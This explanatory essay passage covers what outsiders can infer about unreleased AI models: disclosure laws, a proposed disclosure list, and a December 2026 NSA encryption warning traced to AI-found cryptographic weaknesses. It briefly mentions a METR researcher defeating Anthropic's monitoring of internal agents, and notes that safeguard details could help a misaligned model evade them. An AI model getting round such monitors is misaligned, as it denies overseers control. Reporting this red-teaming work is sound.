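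bits per byte = log-perplexity × number of tokens ÷ (number of bytes × ln 2)

By this measure model A scores 0.29 and model B 0.28, so model B is the better predictor. Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's only because both models split text into tokens in the same way and Microsoft had permission to use the same test text.

Log-perplexity also has a lower limit, probably above zero, but nobody knows where it is. An improvement from 0.76 to 0.70 on OpenAI's code would remove 38% of the avoidable error if the limit were 0.60, but only 13% if it were 0.30. Pachocki expects that small gains near the limit will bring larger jumps in ability.

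### What the law requires

Several laws now require companies to tell governments about internal models, but they give the public much less. Kwon and Casper compared the main rules in January 2026:

| Rule | What it requires | Main weakness for internal models |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, and incident reports within 15 days | Key terms such as "extensively" have no definition |
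| New York's RAISE Act | Similar summaries, and incident reports within 72 hours | The same undefined terms, and no protection for whistleblowers |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | A detailed report when a company puts a model on the market | For internal models, mainly a general safety framework |
| Federal AI risk evaluation bill (proposed) | Code, data and model files on request | No enforcement until a company releases the model |

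New York finalised the RAISE Act after Kwon and Casper wrote their analysis, so some details may have changed. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Kwon and Casper identify gaps in the rules. Companies may be able to argue that a rule does not apply, for example because staff are using a model for research. The rules also treat a model as a finished product, although a company can retrain an internal model or connect it to new systems at any time. Under the EU Code, the company itself decides whether a change is big enough to require a new assessment.

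The third gap is the most serious for anyone trying to find hidden models. Regulators can't ask about a model they don't know exists, and they may depend on the company to tell them about it. The California and New York laws require summaries rather than the underlying test data, and neither gives officials an independent way to verify those summaries. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work at the plants and can see live monitoring data.

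Quarterly reports are also slow compared with the pace of model development. If a company keeps a model undisclosed for two months and the report dates fall at random, there is a one-in-three chance that no report will come due in that time. Even when one does, the summary is confidential, so the California and New York laws may shorten the wait for officials but not for the public.

### A list of what companies could disclose

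Charnock and colleagues propose a more detailed list of disclosures about models' capabilities, use, safety measures and governance. The first two categories would most help an outsider estimate how advanced companies' internal models are. Under capabilities, companies would report how their internal models relate to public ones, how the two differ in important areas such as hacking, and how the internal models score on a few public tests of research and programming. Under use, they would report what the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews.

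The test scores would come at least every 90 days, and sooner after a major update. Outsiders now have to estimate the capability gap from dates, and the scores would give them something close to a direct measure of it. But Charnock and colleagues admit that the best models may be nearing the maximum score on the tests they recommend.

Disclosure would have drawbacks for the companies. A report that a company had moved much of its compute to internal work might push rivals to do the same. Descriptions of how staff use a model could give competitors new ideas, and news that the model works with little supervision could alarm the public or regulators. Details of the safeguards might help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get around them. Running the tests properly also takes staff time and chips.

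Charnock and colleagues think companies could avoid most of these costs by publishing summaries, delaying some details, and giving the rest to regulators or to auditors who have signed confidentiality agreements. As an example of what outsiders with access can add, they cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Without checks like his, most of the items on the list would still be companies' own measurements.

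## What could outsiders infer from the NSA's encryption warning of December 2026?

On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged the people who run America's most sensitive government networks to replace their encryption faster. It explained that AI companies had told the government about new discoveries that made some of today's encryption less secure. The agency did not name the companies or describe the discoveries. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed part of the story, so we can check what outsiders could have inferred from the warning against what the companies admitted.

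Encryption on the internet relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to undo, such as multiplying two large primes in RSA. In elliptic-curve cryptography, a user starts at a public point on a curve, repeats a fixed operation a secret number of times, and publishes the end point. An attacker must work out the secret number from the two points. On a 256-bit curve, such as P-256 or Curve25519, the long-established methods need about 2^128 operations, far too many for any computer. A large quantum computer could break both systems, so in 2024 the US standards institute NIST published *post-quantum* standards to replace them. The main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, where it is extremely hard to find the grid point nearest to a given position. Their lattices are *structured*,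 with repeating patterns that keep the keys small but might also help an attacker. Even so, Patton and Schwabe (2025), in *Prepping for post-quantum*, calculate that agreeing on a key takes 2,272 bytes with a common version of ML-KEM, compared with 64 with a modern elliptic curve.

### Anthropic's lattice papers

Rumours spread for about two weeks before the NSA's warning. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain AI companies had major cryptographic discoveries they had not disclosed, according to Zvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Others claimed on social media that an AI had broken RSA. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that those claims were false.

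On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, reporting results found by unreleased Claude models. The most important paper describes how a quantum computer could solve some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The method is faster than earlier ones only for keys much larger than anyone uses. For real keys it is "dramatically slower", Anthropic wrote in its announcement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) reproduces. Anthropic had tried and failed to turn the method into a practical attack. It still lost some of its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers made it more confident in unstructured ones.

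More than 20 cryptographers had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group that weekend, and Anthropic had shown its drafts to outside cryptographers before publishing. The group called the resources required for the attack "galactic", according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Three researchers who had reviewed the main paper told NPR that the attack was completely impractical. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that it would take a quantum computer with many more atoms than the observable universe contains.

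The group still expected researchers to improve the attack soon, and warned that enlarging the standards' keys might add much less security against quantum computers than people had believed. It recommended continuing the move to the new standards, preferably in *hybrids* that combine two kinds of encryption, so that an attacker has to break both. One reason to continue was that RSA is easier to attack. According to Free Press Journal, Daniele Micciancio of UC San Diego pointed out that a quantum computer could break RSA with far fewer resources.

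### Did the officials contradict themselves?

On 2 December, the NSA warned that the new discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computing, were a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day, the NSA, the White House's cyber office and CISA (the government's civilian cybersecurity agency) said in a joint statement that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* concluded that the agencies could not agree.

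But both statements can be true. If only a rich state can afford an attack, the threat may be immediate but not widespread. Engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, assumed in *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* that a well-resourced state might now be able to break at least one widely used system, which would put a small number of valuable targets at risk.

The two statements also had different audiences. The NSA was writing for operators of military and intelligence networks, whose messages may have to stay secret for decades. Spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once they know how. If a network needs two years to upgrade and its messages have to stay secret for ten, an attack that becomes possible at any time in the next 12 years would expose some of those messages. Few members of the public need their messages to stay secret for that long. In *What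 to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, reads the joint statement as an attempt to reassure the public and agrees that people had no reason to panic.

### The briefing that Cloudflare could not describe

A few hours later, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle publicly supported the government's advice. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal," and added that he could not give all the details yet (TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026)).

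Prince had a commercial interest in the subject. Cloudflare sells internet security and has offered post-quantum encryption since 2022, and its shares rose 15% the next day, according to *The CEO of Cloudflare Is "Vagueposting" About the End of the Internet* (Landymore, 2026). But the company also moved its own deadline for completing the switch from 2029 to 2027, as *'Do Not Ignore This'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports. The new deadline is more convincing than a post on X because Cloudflare has to do the work to meet it.

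The day before the warning, Prince told Fortune that the AI companies' published mathematics was "notably absent" of anything that would compromise modern encryption, but that a company with such a result would have to share it privately first. The interview appeared two days later in *‘This isn’t over’* (Nolan, 2026). If Prince was right about how companies would behave, outsiders could learn very little from the lack of a serious published attack.

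### Three explanations

An outsider reading all this on the evening of 2 December could reasonably have considered three explanations.

There were two reasons to doubt that the NSA was reacting only to Anthropic's lattice papers, which had come out two days earlier. First, it told operators to adopt ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the standards whose mathematics Anthropic had just questioned. An agency alarmed by the papers would probably have looked for alternatives, although one that understood how impractical the attack was might not have. Second, the NSA referred to "companies" in the plural, but only Anthropic had published anything.

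Or the companies might have found a weakness in RSA or elliptic curves and kept it secret. Officials would then want everyone to move to lattice-based cryptography quickly, and they would have good reason to brief a company like Cloudflare in confidence. In July, Anthropic had already disclosed a new attack, found with Claude Mythos Preview, on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme.

The NSA may also have mainly wanted to speed up a change it had already planned. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, and the warning came 30 days before that deadline. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes further deadlines, in 2030 and 2031, that President Trump set in June for the government's most important systems. An agency with slow suppliers might mention a modest AI discovery to make its advice sound more urgent.

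Bayes' rule, the formula for updating an estimate after a company's hint, also works with three explanations and two pieces of evidence, here the recommendation of lattice standards and the briefings with withheld details. Each new probability is that row's product divided by the sum of all three products. The starting probabilities and chances are invented for illustration.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of recommending lattice standards | Chance of withheld briefings | Product | New probability |
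|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's published papers | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.024 | 9% |
| Secret discovery | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.144 | 55% |
| Planned change | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.096 | 36% |

A secret discovery goes from the least likely explanation to the most likely, almost entirely because of the briefings. The recommendation makes the published papers a less likely explanation, but it doesn't help to choose between the other two.

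The result depends heavily on the assumed 0.3 chance of withheld briefings under the planned change. That chance could be higher if the government often briefs companies in confidence about routine security matters. If it were 0.6, the planned change would become the more likely explanation, with 53% against 40% for a secret discovery. Nobody outside the government knows whether 0.3 or 0.6 is closer to the truth.

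Multiplying the chances also assumes that, under each explanation, the two pieces of evidence are independent. This is doubtful, because the same officials may have written the advice and arranged the briefings. If the two overlapped as much as the numbers allow, with the less likely one never happening without the other, the chance of seeing both would be the smaller of the two numbers in each row. The probability of the secret discovery would then fall to 44%, and that of Anthropic's published papers would rise from 9% to 22%.

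Mozilla also sped up its plans that week, but it was responding to the NSA and had not learned what the discoveries were. Bitcoin, which uses elliptic curves to prove who owns which coins, fell by as much as 14%, but most traders probably knew no more than Mozilla did. Neither reaction should have changed the outsider's estimate much, because the outsider had already counted the NSA's warning.

### Clues in the NSA's advice

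Valsorda inferred more from the details of the advice. The NSA told operators to check their systems for certain algorithms, including elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521. It did not list RSA. It suggested P-384 or RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap where the new standards were not yet practical. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He also inferred that the attack ran on ordinary computers, because a new quantum method would not be such a threat without a big advance in quantum computers, and nobody had mentioned one.

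The list is weaker evidence than it looks. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, explains that the NSA usually approves only one algorithm of each broad type, so an algorithm it leaves out is not necessarily insecure. The agency had not approved any of the listed algorithms for national security systems, and it would probably have published much the same list if it were only enforcing its existing policy. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi insisted that a break of 256-bit curves was still only a hypothesis, according to Cybernews' *No longer a drill*. Prince, unlike the NSA, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected.

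The NSA's departures from its usual advice are better evidence. It had long opposed hybrids, but in December it allowed one that combines ML-KEM with X25519, a key exchange based on the 256-bit Curve25519. That hybrid is the most widely available option, so allowing it suggests that the NSA cared more about speed than about its usual preferences. Its stated reasons also changed. On 1 October the NSA (2026) announced post-quantum measures for the same networks and presented them as protection against quantum computing. By December it was also citing discoveries by AI companies. If it had only wanted to enforce its January deadline, it could have repeated the October announcement.

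### What the companies confirmed

Outsiders soon had direct statements as well as these clues. On the day of the warning, an unnamed US official told The Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery than the one Anthropic had published. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* carries the Journal's article. Prince also said that his briefing had nothing to do with the lattice papers, according to IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'*.

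On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models "in recent months", they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had reported these weaknesses to the government, whose 2 December announcement referred to them. According to the statement, the weaknesses were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

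This rules out the published papers as the source of the warning, unless both companies and the government were lying. The secret discovery was the right explanation. The planned change may still have affected the timing, since the January deadline gave the NSA a convenient moment to speak. The companies consulted the government about what to disclose and when, so their statement does not independently confirm the official account. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the companies' statement as part of a coordinated effort to calm people after a week of conflicting warnings.

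The statement is still fairly believable because it commits the companies to the expensive work of replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Anthropic had also just sold shares to the public, so a false claim about a discovery this important could expose it to lawsuits.

The two companies may have found the same weakness or different ones. Either way, both succeeded within months of each other, which suggests that neither is far ahead of the other at this kind of mathematics and that another developer could soon catch up. The companies seem to expect this, since they warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". A rival might not have to repeat the work. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that thieves could steal any new codebreaking methods from the companies that discovered them.

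It is less clear how far these unreleased models are ahead of public ones. OpenAI and Anthropic said they were adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. That suggests they think the commercial models might already be able to help, or soon will be. The companies did not say whether they had tried to find the same weaknesses with a released model.

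### Did the NSA already know?

The NSA may have learned of the weakness from the companies, or it may have known for years. In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, the blogger Wang (2026) suspects that the agency knew by 2015 and spoke up only because AI models could now find it too. In 2015 the NSA dropped P-256 from its approved list. The new list required a security level of 192 bits for elliptic curves but only 128 for RSA. The NSA also advised suppliers who had not yet moved to elliptic curves not to spend much on doing so. Wang asks how the NSA could be confident that P-384 was safe if it had heard about the attack only weeks earlier.

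These facts have more ordinary explanations. The 2015 list covered Top Secret information, for which the agency had already required P-384. The NSA said at the time that progress in quantum computing had made elliptic curves a poor long-term choice. The agency also doesn't need much confidence in P-384 to recommend it as a stopgap. Wang's theory might explain why the NSA had opposed hybrids, since adding a curve it knew to be weak would be pointless. But Valsorda thinks the NSA's decision to accept one supports the agency's original explanation, that hybrids are needlessly complicated.

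If Wang is right, the NSA was at least 11 years ahead of the public, a lead comparable to its longest known one in cryptography. But that lead would be in mathematics and would not show that the agency had better AI than the companies. The NSA would probably have given the same advice whether it had just lost an old secret or just learned something new, so the warning can't show which happened.

### What is still secret

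OpenAI and Anthropic have not said which systems are weak, how much an attack would cost or exactly when they discovered the weaknesses. They are also withholding their methods. The public knows that some unreleased models can find serious weaknesses in encryption, but without these details it cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are.

Outside researchers may be working on similar attacks. Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* describes a paper that researchers in Bochum, Germany, posted in late October. Nobody had formally reviewed it. They claim that an ordinary computer can attack a b-bit elliptic curve in about

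2^(c × b ÷ (log b)^(1/4)) operations

where c is an unknown constant. If c is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, breaking P-256 would take about 2^152 operations, which is worse than the old methods. If c is 0.5, it would take about 2^76, which a rich state could probably manage, while P-384 would still need about 2^112. That would fit the NSA's advice well, but the researchers gave no practical cost for P-256, and nothing public links their work to the companies' discoveries.

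The most convincing disclosure would be a demonstration. If a company recovered the secret key for a curve chosen by independent cryptographers, anyone could check the answer without the company publishing its method. A curve smaller than P-256 would be enough to show that the method worked, and the time and computing power used would help experts estimate what an attack on P-256 would require.

Working out the disclosure lag would require dated records. A company can create such a record without revealing its discovery by publishing a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a document. When the company later releases the document, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text existed on the earlier date. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson tried something similar on 29 November with the title of Anthropic's main lattice paper, which he said he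 had been briefed on. He left out the random text that prevents guessing, and by 7:10 the next morning someone had worked out the title.
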